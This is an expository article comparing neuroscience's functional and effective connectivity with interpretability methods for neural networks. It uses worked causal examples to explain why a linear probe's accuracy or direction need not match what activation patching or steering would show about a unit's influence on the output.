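# Functional and effective connectivity as a model for separating probes from causal interventions in neural network interpretability

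## The two neuroscience terms and their counterparts in artificial networks

In neuroscience, two parts of the brain have functional connectivity when their activity is statistically dependent, for instance when it rises and falls together. Effective connectivity is the influence that one part exerts on another. A third term, structural connectivity, refers to the physical wiring (axons and synapses) that carries this influence.

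Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what artificial neural networks compute, face a similar choice. They can record a network's internal numbers and look for statistical relations in them, or they can change those numbers and see how the output changes. How well the neuroscience terms fit these methods depends on details of both fields, including how artificial networks work.

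### Inside an artificial network

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which holds one number while the network processes an input. That number is the unit's activation. To compute it, the network takes the activations of the units that feed into this one, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

h = f(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

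The weights w₁, w₂ and so on belong to the connections, b is a constant, and f is often a function that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which stay fixed in ordinary use, so only the activations vary from input to input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which is also called an "activation".

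Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back. Everything one layer passes to a later one goes through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to record activity and to intervene.

Single units are often hard to interpret, so researchers also look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across many units. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum:

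h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, and training pushes nearly all the coefficients a₁, a₂, … to zero on any given input. Each direction d is a sparse autoencoder feature. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) mentions a well-known example, a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in a language model. Such features are easier to interpret than single units, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, caution that the same activity can be decomposed in other ways.

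### Probes and interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled reviews, saves the residual stream vector h at the last token of each, and fits a linear probe. The probe consists of a list of coefficients w and a constant b, chosen to make w·h + b positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. Fitting changes w and b but not the model. The researcher then tests the probe on reviews that were not used for fitting. If it beats a stated baseline, such as always guessing the more common label, a linear probe can decode sentiment from those activations.

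Similarly, a person reading an electricity meter may guess correctly nearly every time whether anyone is at home, but turning the dial by hand would not bring anyone home.

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. The notation is do(h := v). The influence of h on the output Y, for that input and that value, is the change the intervention produces:

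influence = Y under do(h := v) − Y in the untouched run

In the house, this is pulling one fuse and walking round to see which lights have gone out.

The common interventions differ mainly in the choice of v. Ablation removes a unit's or direction's contribution by substituting zero, an average, or a value sampled from another input. Activation patching copies the value from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher might take an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction d to the activation h, so v = h + αd.

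### From spike trains to brain scans

The terms functional connectivity and effective connectivity grew out of the problem of telling whether two neurons fire independently. An electrode in a brain picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and experimenters could study this question once they could record two neurons at the same time. Perkel, Gerstein and Moore (1967), in *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes*, showed how to test two spike trains for independence and how to diagnose the source of any dependence. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, trace the idea of effective connectivity to Gerstein and Perkel's early work on such recordings. McIntosh (2010) dates the terms themselves to a later paper, published in 1987 by Ad Aertsen and others.

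Two neurons that both respond to a flash of light will tend to fire together whether or not any connection runs between them. Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamics of neuronal firing correlation*, developed a correction for this. The experimenter repeats one stimulus many times and counts, for every pair of moments u and v after it begins, how often neuron 1 fired at u and neuron 2 at v. From the average count the experimenter subtracts what the two neurons' separate average responses predict, then divides by the standard deviations s₁ and s₂ of those responses:

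C(u,v) = [mean of n₁(u)n₂(v) − mean of n₁(u) × mean of n₂(v)] / [s₁(u) s₂(v)]

Aertsen and colleagues interpreted what was left as interaction between the neurons. The procedure recovered the circuit used to generate simulated spike trains. In recordings from real neurons, it showed "effective connectivity" changing rapidly, in time with the stimulus.

In 1991 Aertsen and Gerstein, in *Dynamic Aspects of Neuronal Cooperativity*, equated effective connectivity with the "simplest possible circuit diagram" that reproduces the timing relations between the recorded neurons. They cautioned that this diagram shows little of the anatomy, since it omits any connection too quiet to detect during the recording and cannot rule out additional neurons between the recorded ones.

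Aertsen and Gerstein's data from the visual cortex of a cat show why they wanted a term separate from anatomy. They compared the correlations in the 28 pairs among eight neurons while a bar of light at a fixed tilt swept across the animal's field of view in one of two opposite directions. The pattern of correlations differed between the two directions even after they corrected for the stimulus's direct effect on each cell. They concluded that structural connectivity is close to stationary, while a second kind, which they called "functional (or effective)" connectivity, can change within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They used both names for the same thing. Today, the corrected correlation C(u,v) is treated as a measure of functional connectivity, and the circuit diagram that would explain it describes effective connectivity.

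Functional and effective connectivity became separate terms in brain imaging. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow, a rough index of neural activity. *Functional Connectivity* (Friston, Frith and colleagues, 1993) used PET scans of people doing a verbal fluency task to look for brain areas whose activity varied together, and defined functional connectivity as the correlation over time between measurements of activity in different areas. In the same year, Friston and Frith (1993) presented a way to measure effective connectivity from PET, using concepts from electrophysiology, and applied it to 12 consecutive blood-flow measurements taken during a verbal fluency task. Friston (1994) then reviewed the difference between the two terms as a basic distinction of the field. He returned to it in a 2011 review that he called a polemic, and two of its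 three parts discuss the distinction.

The 2013 definitions are a little wider. Friston, Moran and Seth define functional connectivity as any statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, whatever produced it. This dependence can be expressed as mutual information (how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other). Effective connectivity always has a direction, and it holds between the hidden neuronal states behind the measurements, so any statement about it rests on an explicit model. The division into structural, functional and effective connectivity remains standard. *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers in Tinnitus* (2025), a clinical review, gives the direct projections linking the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex as an example of structural connectivity. Its example of functional connectivity is the stronger coupling between the hippocampus and a neighbouring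 region while a person recalls something.

For effective connectivity, *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, an introduction to one of the fitting methods, offers a two-region example. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activity of two regions. Then

rate of change of x₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

and a₁₂ is the effective connectivity from region 2 to region 1: how fast region 1 responds to a change in region 2 if everything else stays put. Razi and Friston (2016), in *The connected brain*, add that functional connectivity can be derived from effective connectivity, while the reverse derivation fails. A three-region chain illustrates the asymmetry. If region 1 drives region 2 and region 2 drives region 3, then, as *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* explains, all three become statistically dependent. The two arrows settle the correlations, but someone who has only the correlations sees three links and no arrows.

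### The correspondence

| Neuroscience term | In a brain | Nearest counterpart in an artificial network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural connectivity | Axons and synapses | Weights | Weights are numbers that anyone with the model's files can read off |
| Functional connectivity | Correlation between the recorded activity of two areas | Correlation between two activations across many inputs; more loosely, a probe's accuracy | A probe links activations to a label, which need not be any part of the network |
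| Effective connectivity | Influence of one area on another | Change produced by patching or ablation | Neuroscientists usually estimate it by fitting a model to recordings, without intervening |

Aertsen and Gerstein's contrast between steady wiring and shifting influence applies well to artificial networks. Some units have a function f that turns negative sums into zero. When such a unit's sum is far below zero, a small change in a unit feeding into it has no effect on its activation, even if the weight between them is large. On another input, the sum is positive and the same connection passes the change on. The weight is the same in both runs, so a researcher cannot tell from the weights alone which units influence which others on a particular input.

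The terms also help to sort methods that usually appear side by side. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) matches tools for studying brains with tools for studying language models. At the level of physical implementation, the brain tools include single-neuron recordings, brain scans and optogenetics, and the tools for artificial networks include sparse autoencoders and activation patching. Each list mixes methods that observe with methods that intervene. Optogenetics uses light to switch neurons on or off, and activation patching overwrites an activation. The other methods named here describe activity as it occurs.

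### Probes and decoding

Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between h_A and h_B, the activity of two parts of the same system. The sentiment probe instead measures a dependence between the network's activity, h, and z, a label that the researcher chose and attached to each review. z may not correspond to any part of the network. Neuroscientists call this procedure decoding, not functional connectivity. They train a classifier to predict something from brain activity, such as what a person is looking at, and report how often it succeeds. Probing is decoding applied to an artificial network. The strict counterpart of functional connectivity would be a correlation between two units, or two features, over many inputs.

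*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that a correlation between two regions in a brain scan does not show which variables the regions represent or what transformation links them. A probe identifies a variable but reads only one location, so it does not show where in the network the information goes next, or whether it goes anywhere.

Hu and colleagues describe that gap as the difference between all the information an observer could decode and the information that later stages of the computation use. They cite a 2018 study of human vision by Grootswagers and others, in which the category of a seen object could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. Before researchers can ask the corresponding question about an artificial network, they have the extra step of choosing something inside it to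 stand for the label, often the probe's own direction w. They then intervene on that. The direction that predicts the label best need not be one that later layers respond to.

### Effective connectivity as an estimate

By definition effective connectivity is influence, so it is tempting to treat the term as the neuroscientist's word for intervention. In practice most estimates of it come from recordings of brains that nobody perturbed. Marrelec, Bellec and Benali (2006), in *Exploring large-scale brain networks in functional MRI*, describe one method, structural equation modelling, which writes the activity of each region d as a weighted sum of the activity of the others:

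y_d = Σ k_{d,e} y_e

The researcher decides in advance which of the coefficients k are zero. A fitting procedure then adjusts the others until the model's covariances are close to those in the scans. The resulting k_{d,e} is interpreted as the strength with which region e acts on region d. The input data are still statistical dependencies, so inferring influence from them depends on the model, and most of all on which connections the researcher ruled out. Marrelec and colleagues call this reliance on a prior model the method's major drawback. Dynamic causal modelling, the most popular approach today, uses hidden states and equations over time, but it also obtains its coupling strengths by fitting a model to data.

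Activation patching doesn't need such a model to show that a change in h altered the output, because the researcher made the change. Its counterpart in neuroscience is an experiment that stimulates or silences neurons. Calling a patching result "effective connectivity" therefore understates the causal evidence, and a reader who mistakes a published effective-connectivity estimate for an experimental result will think the evidence for it is stronger than it is.

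The quantities also differ, because the coefficient a₁₂ describes a direct effect with everything else held fixed, whereas an ordinary patch lets all later parts of the network respond. In the three-region chain, region 1 has no effective connection to region 3, but a patch on the first unit of an artificial chain would still change the third through the second.

Neuroscientists do not fully agree on what the terms mean. Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, acknowledge confusion over how to define effective connectivity. They treat its methods as the subset of functional-connectivity methods explicitly designed to infer causal interactions from statistical associations. They would also redefine functional connectivity as causal interaction, arguing that defining it by the statistic is like defining the moon as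 the photons that reach one's eye. Researchers also classify particular methods differently. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal's future. Friston, Moran and Seth consider it a measure of functional connectivity, while Reid and colleagues list it among the effective-connectivity approaches.

The complaint about the moon is fair if all such research aims to find out what acts on what. The older usage is still more useful for a comparison with artificial networks, because it keeps a separate name for dependence that nobody has yet explained. That distinction is the part of the vocabulary that applies unchanged to artificial networks. A sentiment probe can be right on 95 per cent of new reviews while an intervention along its direction leaves the model's output unchanged, and these results would not contradict each other.

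## Why a statistical dependence does not settle what influences what

Such results are compatible because a probe's accuracy and an intervention's effect measure different things. Causal inference, the study of what data can show about cause and effect, has a standard way of separating them. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

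### Pearl's three levels

Questions of association have the form P(y | h), the probability that the output is y among runs in which activation h happened to have a certain value. In Pearl's example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Anyone with the sales records can find this by counting.

Questions about interventions concern P(y | do(h)), the probability of output y when someone sets h to a given value. Pearl asks what would happen to sales if a shop doubled its price. The shop's records may include days when the price was that high, but the shop had a reason for charging more on those days, and that reason may also have affected demand.

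A counterfactual question is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is P(y_h | h′, y′), the probability that the output would have been y if the activation had been set to h, given that the activation was in fact h′ and the output was y′. Pearl points out that a controlled trial does not answer this kind of question, because nobody can rerun the trial on the patients who took the drug to see how they do without it.

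Data from one level generally cannot answer questions from a higher level, but they can always answer questions from a lower one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats passive observation as an intervention that sets nothing, so a complete list of what every intervention does already includes what a recording would show. The asymmetry that Razi and Friston noted between effective and functional connectivity is an example. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and others that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual questions open.

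Training a probe is a form of supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples), which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places at the level of association. *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (Mehler and Kording, 2018) places connectivity estimates from brain recordings at the same level, because unrecorded neurons may drive both measured signals.

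### A unit that predicts the output without influencing it

Let z be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, with both equally common. A small network has two units, a and b, and an output y:

a = z
b = z, but with the wrong sign on 5 per cent of inputs
y = a

A probe on b decodes z with 95 per cent accuracy. Since y always equals z, b also has a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with the output. Setting b changes nothing, because y is computed from a alone. In Pearl's notation,

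P(y = 1 | b = 1) = 0.95
P(y = 1 | do(b := 1)) = 0.5

The review, z, is a common cause of b and y. Seeing b = 1 is evidence that the review is favourable, and a favourable review makes y = 1. Setting b by hand removes the review's influence on b, so b's value is no longer evidence about the review.

A researcher who has recorded the common cause can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention without performing it. Pearl gives the formula for a variable z that affects both of the others:

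P(y | do(b)) = Σ P(y | b, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

For b = 1 and y = 1 this gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. But the formula is valid only if the researcher already knows which variables affect which, and it needs cases in which b and z disagree. The 5 per cent of errors supply those cases for b, but a never differs from z.

Suppose a second network has the rule y = z, and its variable a is connected to nothing. Recordings of z, a, b and y from the two networks are identical, no matter how long the recordings are. Yet setting a to −1 makes every output −1 in the first network and has no effect in the second.

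### A unit that influences the output without predicting it

The opposite failure needs one more variable. Let r be some other property of the input, unrelated to z and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The network is now

u₁ = zr
u₂ = r
y = u₁ × u₂

Since r × r = 1, the output again equals z. But whatever z is, u₁ and u₂ are each +1 as often as −1, so neither is correlated with z or y. Reversing the sign of u₁ still reverses y on every input. Many staircase lights work the same way, with a switch at each end. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but you can't tell from the position of one switch whether the light is on.

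A probe that uses both units may still fail. A logistic probe, the usual linear kind, computes a score w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + k and turns it into a probability that z = 1. When both weights and the constant k are zero, a small change in a weight improves the fit only if its unit correlates with the label. Neither unit does, and the function minimised during fitting has a single lowest point, so with enough data the fitted weights are zero and the probe does no better than chance. (A linear rule chosen only to maximise the number of right answers could do better, by getting three of the four combinations of u₁ and u₂ right.) If the researcher adds the product u₁u₂ as a third input, the probe is correct every time. The activations already contained the information, but in a form that this class of probe could not use. Researchers therefore have to name the class of probe when they claim that a variable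 is or is not decodable.

The table puts the three relevant units through Pearl's three levels.

| Question | Unit a | Unit b | Unit u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: how often is y = 1 when the unit happens to be 1? | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Intervention: how often is y = 1 when someone sets the unit to 1? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual: when the unit and y were both −1, how likely is it that y would have been 1 if the unit had been 1? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

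Under intervention, b and u₁ look the same. Setting u₁ to 1 makes y equal to r, which is +1 half the time, just as y was before. The influence of u₁ appears only when the researcher compares the same run with and without the change, or looks separately at the runs with u₂ = 1 and those with u₂ = −1. Influence measured against the unchanged run is therefore counterfactual. The choice of average also matters, because setting u₁ to 1 raises y on a quarter of inputs, lowers it on another quarter and leaves the rest alone. The signed changes therefore average to zero even though half the outputs have changed.

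### One set of correlations, many patterns of influence

In both networks the trouble came from looking at only some of the variables or some of the relations between them. Complete recordings can fall short too. Consider two units whose activity changes continuously:

dx₁ = (−x₁ + s x₂) dt + √2 dW₁
dx₂ = (−s x₁ − x₂) dt + √2 dW₂

Each unit drifts back towards zero and receives independent random noise, dW₁ and dW₂. The number s is the effective connectivity. Unit 2 acts on unit 1 with strength s, and unit 1 acts on unit 2 with strength −s. When s = 0, the units evolve independently.

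Let A be the matrix of coefficients, with rows (−1, s) and (−s, −1). Once the system has settled, the covariance matrix S of the two activities at a single moment satisfies

AS + SAᵀ + 2I = 0

where I is the identity matrix. If S = I, the left side becomes A + Aᵀ + 2I. The two off-diagonal terms, s and −s, cancel, and the diagonal gives −2 + 2 = 0. So the covariance is the identity for every s. The units have variance 1 and correlation 0 whether they ignore each other or push each other hard. Someone who has only the correlations therefore cannot recover s.

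Bhandari (2026), in *Measuring the Arrow of Time*, proves the general version. Plotting x₁ against x₂ over a long recording gives a cloud of points around zero. The covariance describes the shape of the cloud and, together with the strength of the random kicks, determines how strongly the system returns towards the centre. It does not determine whether the system also circulates around the cloud on its way back, or the speed s of that circulation. For n units, n(n−1)/2 numbers remain undetermined, which is one for two units and 28 for eight. *Sparse dynamic network reconstruction through L1-regularization of a Lyapunov equation* (2024) shows three different connection matrices for eight units, all with the same covariance.

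The missing number, s, can be recovered from covariances between the units at different times. The covariance between x₁ now and x₂ a time τ earlier is e^(−τ) sin(sτ), and swapping the units reverses its sign. For s = 2 and τ = 1 the two values are 0.33 and −0.33; for s = 0 both are zero. But sampling once per unit of time gives the same values for s = 2 and s = 2 + 2π, because the faster system makes exactly one extra turn between samples. Bhandari shows that s can be recovered as long as the system turns less than half a circle between samples.

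Neuroscientists apply this relation to real recordings. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) combines equal-time and time-lagged covariances to estimate directed connections among cortical neurons grown in a dish, using voltage recordings made at eight ages of the culture. *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping* (2014) seems to contradict Bhandari's result. It proves that, in certain models of spiking networks, correlation structure uniquely determines effective connectivity, apart from exceptions such as a connection matrix with a zero eigenvalue. The proof takes as given how the neurons respond to their input. Such assumptions can make it possible to infer influence from correlation, but the inference is then only as reliable as the assumptions.

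Timing can also mislead. Bhandari gives an example in which a signal y depends only on the square of the previous value of x, plus noise. When x is symmetric around zero, every lagged covariance between the two is zero, much as the correlations of u₁ were. Bhandari's remedy is similar too, and adds the squares as extra signals. A lag can also appear when neither signal influences the other. News that breaks during the London afternoon shows up in Tokyo's closing prices a calendar day later because of time zones, whether or not London's market affects Tokyo's. Razi and Friston make the same point with a barometer, which falls before rain without causing it.

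In a network that processes its input layer by layer, influence within a pass can run only from earlier layers to later ones. A lag between an early unit and a late one therefore adds little information about the direction of influence, and the input could still be a common cause of both units.

### Why a probe's direction is not a direction of influence

It is natural to reuse a probe's direction for steering. The formula for the simplest probe shows why this may not work. A least-squares probe chooses w to make w·h as close as possible to the label z on average. With h and z centred on zero, the best choice is

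w = Σ⁻¹c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each unit with z. Everything on the right side describes the data. The layers after h do not appear, so a researcher could replace them all with different ones and get the same probe.

Influence depends on precisely those later layers. For a small push v, the change in the output is approximately

Δy ≈ Jv

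where J, the Jacobian, contains the slope of the output with respect to each unit of h. Its value depends on the weights of the later layers and on the activation at which the researcher evaluates it. The covariance of the dataset does not enter.

A two-unit example makes the gap as large as it can be. Let n be noise with variance 1, unrelated to z, and let

h₁ = z + n
h₂ = n

The second unit contains nothing about z, but it contains the noise that obscures z in the first. The formula gives w = (1, −1), and the probe recovers z exactly, because h₁ − h₂ = z. Suppose the next layer computes y = h₁ + h₂, so that J = (1, 1). Steering along the probe's direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so y does not change. Steering along c = (1, 0), the direction in which the average favourable and unfavourable reviews differ, does change y.

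If the noise instead reached the second unit with its sign reversed, so that h₂ = −n, the same formula would give w = (1, 1), the direction in which this output is most sensitive. The later layer is the same in both cases. Changing only the correlations among its inputs takes the probe's direction from having no influence on the output to having the greatest possible for a push of its length.

Neuroscientists met this problem when they tried to read meaning into the weights of brain decoders. In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discussed which methods allow such readings. One of their cases is a surgeon who has to decide where to remove brain tissue and so needs to know where a function originates. A decoder's weights could mislead the surgeon, since a recording site that picks up only noise can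 get a large weight for helping to cancel that noise elsewhere, as h₂ does. The correction is to multiply by the covariance again:

pattern = Σw

In the example, this transformation returns (1, 0), with a value of zero for the noise unit. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same transformation to the weights of classifiers trained on brain scans.

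Comparing a decoding model with an encoding model, which predicts each unit from z, helps show what influences what. In the example, h₂ matters for decoding but not for encoding, which shows that the label does not affect it. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) sets out which causal conclusions each type of model supports in each type of experiment, and shows that using both on the same data can narrow down the causal structure further. These rules apply to any encoding or decoding model trained on experimental data, including probes.

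The corrected pattern shows which activations vary with the label, but not what later layers do with those activations. In the copying network, for example, unit b has a strong pattern but no influence.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two directions with a single formula:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ_W is the covariance within each class, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A small λ gives a direction close to the best linear separator, and a larger λ moves it towards Δμ. In the language models tested, the best steering directions lay closer to Δμ than the best probes did, so probing and steering worked best with different values of λ.

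### Three factors behind a steering effect

The direction Δμ is often a better guess than w, but it too comes from the data alone. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) start instead from the Jacobian of a language model and ask what has to be true for steering to make a concept appear in the text.

A language model's last step turns a list of scores, one per token in its vocabulary, into probabilities. Call the scores ℓ and the probabilities p. Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a list m, with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The total probability of the concept's tokens, m·p, measures how strongly the output expresses it. Now add a small vector v to the activation h. The scores change by

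Δℓ ≈ Jv

Because probabilities must add up to 1, a token gains only if its score rises by more than the average rise, with each token weighted by its probability:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δℓᵢ − average of Δℓ)

Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the average of m × Δℓ minus the average of m times the average of Δℓ. That is the definition of a covariance, taken over the vocabulary with each token weighted by its probability. And a covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

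change in concept probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(m) × corr(m, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity. It is large when the push spreads the scores apart, and near zero when the push has little effect on later layers or they raise all scores equally. Responsiveness, σ(m), depends only on the current output. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which peaks at q = 0.5 and shrinks when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, which is positive when the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to other tokens, and negative when it lowers them.

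Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5, and a push raises the first token's score by 0.2. Capacity is 0.1, responsiveness is 0.5 and alignment is 1, so the first token's probability rises by their product, 0.05. If its probability had started at 0.01, the same rise in score would have added only about 0.002.

The product is a mathematical identity for infinitesimal pushes, but it was an open question whether it also describes pushes large enough to be useful. Shafran and Geva tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral) and 50 concepts, among them expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had another language model complete 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", with and without each concept. From the activations on these texts they computed two directions per concept, a linear probe and a difference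 of means. They defined a concept's tokens as those that occurred only in the texts expressing it. This criterion is rough because it also includes words that appeared in those texts by accident.

The capacity formula predicts how far a push along a direction should move the whole output distribution. Shafran and Geva compared the prediction with the actual shift for 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the two agreed closely. They then measured how many directions share the model's sensitivity. Their measure equals k when the sensitivity is spread evenly over k directions, and its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model. The residual stream has several thousand dimensions, so this is only 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of them. Which directions these are varies with the context. Probes had 38 per cent more capacity than random directions, and difference-of-means directions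 had 26 per cent more than probes.

Pushing along a direction mainly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely. As long as the text stayed fluent, the most probable 2.5 per cent of tokens received about 94.5 per cent of the added probability. Random directions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the context, rather than the choice of direction, limits which tokens gain probability.

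Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would promote a concept most efficiently in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles to each other. A direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the local direction's alignment in those layers, and at most 40 per cent in later layers.

In the product network y = u₁u₂, for example, the slope of y with respect to u₁ is u₂, so raising u₁ raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest. Although u₁ always affects the output, no fixed change to u₁ moves y toward 1 on every input.

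Within one text, capacity can also be high at a position where alignment is low. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed along a direction for "green" at different positions. The last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The push at "green", seven positions earlier, therefore had a 3.2 times larger predicted effect on the final answer.

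For their main test, Shafran and Geva used 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases in which all three factors were high, low capacity cut the concept's gain by 84 per cent and low responsiveness cut it by 95 per cent. With low alignment, steering along a concept's direction could make the concept less likely. When all three factors were low, steering had almost no effect. The product of the three factors also helped in choosing where to steer. Steering only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average.

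One remedy for probes whose directions can fall largely outside the sensitive 1 per cent is to keep them inside it. Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivity over many contexts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained a linear probe that could use only those. The slopes have to be squared before averaging, because in the product network the unsquared slopes average to zero. They used these probes, which they called "causal probes", to steer text generated from 16 neutral openings, and another language model graded each text on its fluency and how clearly it expressed the concept. Compared with ordinary probes, the median score rose by 118 per cent for Gemma, 57 per cent for Qwen, 23 per cent for Mistral and 17 per cent for Llama. Most of the gain came from clearer expression of the concept, and fluency changed little. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to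 90.4 per cent.

The small loss of accuracy means that directions that affect the output also contained nearly all the information the probes needed for detection. The ordinary training objective contains no Jacobian, so it does not favor those directions. But the causal probes often steered about as well as the plain difference of means, which requires no Jacobian. Training a causal probe may therefore add little if the goal is only to steer, but it provides a single direction for both detection and steering, with a loss of about three points of accuracy.

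## Brain studies that test estimated influence against stimulation

Neuroscientists can rarely set the activity of a chosen brain area and watch the rest of the brain respond, so they usually estimate influence from timing or an explicit model instead. In a few cases, researchers have checked these methods against an answer known from another source.

### Granger causality

The usual test for Granger causality from signal X to signal Y fits two regressions that predict Y from its own past, one without X's past and one with it:

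y_t = a₁y_{t−1} + a₂y_{t−2} + … + e_t
y_t = a₁′y_{t−1} + a₂′y_{t−2} + … + b₁x_{t−1} + b₂x_{t−2} + … + e′_t

It then compares the sizes of the errors:

F(X→Y) = ln(variance of e / variance of e′)

If X's past does not improve the prediction, F is zero. If it reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8, F is 0.22. Friston and colleagues note that the researcher can include the past of other recorded signals in both regressions, which guards against common causes among those signals.

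The coefficients b are still not effective connectivity. Razi and Friston show that regression on activity sampled at intervals of δ gives coefficients from the matrix exp(δA), where A contains the true connections. For example, in a chain from region 1 through region 2 to region 3, where all activity decays at rate 1 and all connections have strength 1, the coefficient from region 1 to region 3 is δ²e^(−δ)/2. It is not zero, although no direct connection joins them, because activity has time to pass through region 2 between samples. For δ = 1 it is 0.18, half the coefficient from region 1 to region 2.

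### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) starts from an equation for neural activity that nobody observes directly:

dx/dt = (A + u₁B¹ + u₂B² + …)x + Cu + w

Here x lists the activity of the regions, u lists the experimental inputs (such as pictures on a screen or an instruction to pay attention), and w is random fluctuation. The matrix A contains the connection strengths when there is no input. Each matrix B describes how much one input changes those strengths, and C describes how strongly the inputs drive the regions directly. Suppose pictures (u₁) drive region 1, and attention (u₂) strengthens the connection from region 1 to region 2:

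dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁
dx₂/dt = (0.4 + 0.2u₂)x₁ − x₂

The 0.4 belongs to A, the 0.2 to B², and the coefficient 1 in front of u₁ to C. Region 1 acts on region 2 with strength 0.4 normally and 0.6 when the person pays attention.

A second set of equations describes how neural activity produces the measured signal. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), this signal comes from changes in blood supply, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. DCM models the lag separately for each region.

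To test for a connection, the researcher fits one model that includes it and one that fixes it at zero. The models compete on their evidence, which is the probability a model gives to the recorded data, averaged over all the parameter values it allowed in advance:

p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

Adding an unnecessary connection to a model tends to lower its evidence, even if the best fit improves, because the model spreads its probability over many data sets that did not occur. Razi and Friston give the usual threshold for strong evidence as a difference of 3 in log evidence between two models, or odds of about 20 to 1.

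### The objection from unrecorded neurons

Mehler and Kording argue that none of this can establish influence in a typical brain recording. An experimenter may record a few hundred neurons, each of which receives input from a great many unrecorded neurons. If one recorded neuron seems to affect another, an unrecorded neuron that drives both could have produced the same data.

They also count how much a recording leaves open. Suppose N neurons follow the rule x_t = Ax_{t−1} + noise, and the experimenter sees only K signals, y = Mx, each a mixture of many neurons. The correlations between the signals at one time step and the next are

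R = MAVMᵀ

where V is the covariance of all the neurons. R has K² entries and A has N², so N² − K² numbers remain free. With 1,000 neurons and two signals, that is 999,996 out of a million. Scanning more people does not reduce it.

Even the sign of an estimated influence can be wrong. In one of Mehler and Kording's examples, neuron A is active and neuron B quiet in one state of attention, and the reverse holds in another. Within each state, A excites B. Someone who pools the data without knowing the state finds a negative correlation and may conclude that A inhibits B. They also cite a simulation in which hiding 20 per cent of the neurons lowered the quality of the reconstructed network from 100 to 70 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. They allow an exception for very fast recordings of sparsely connected neurons, where a signal has no time to arrive by an indirect route.

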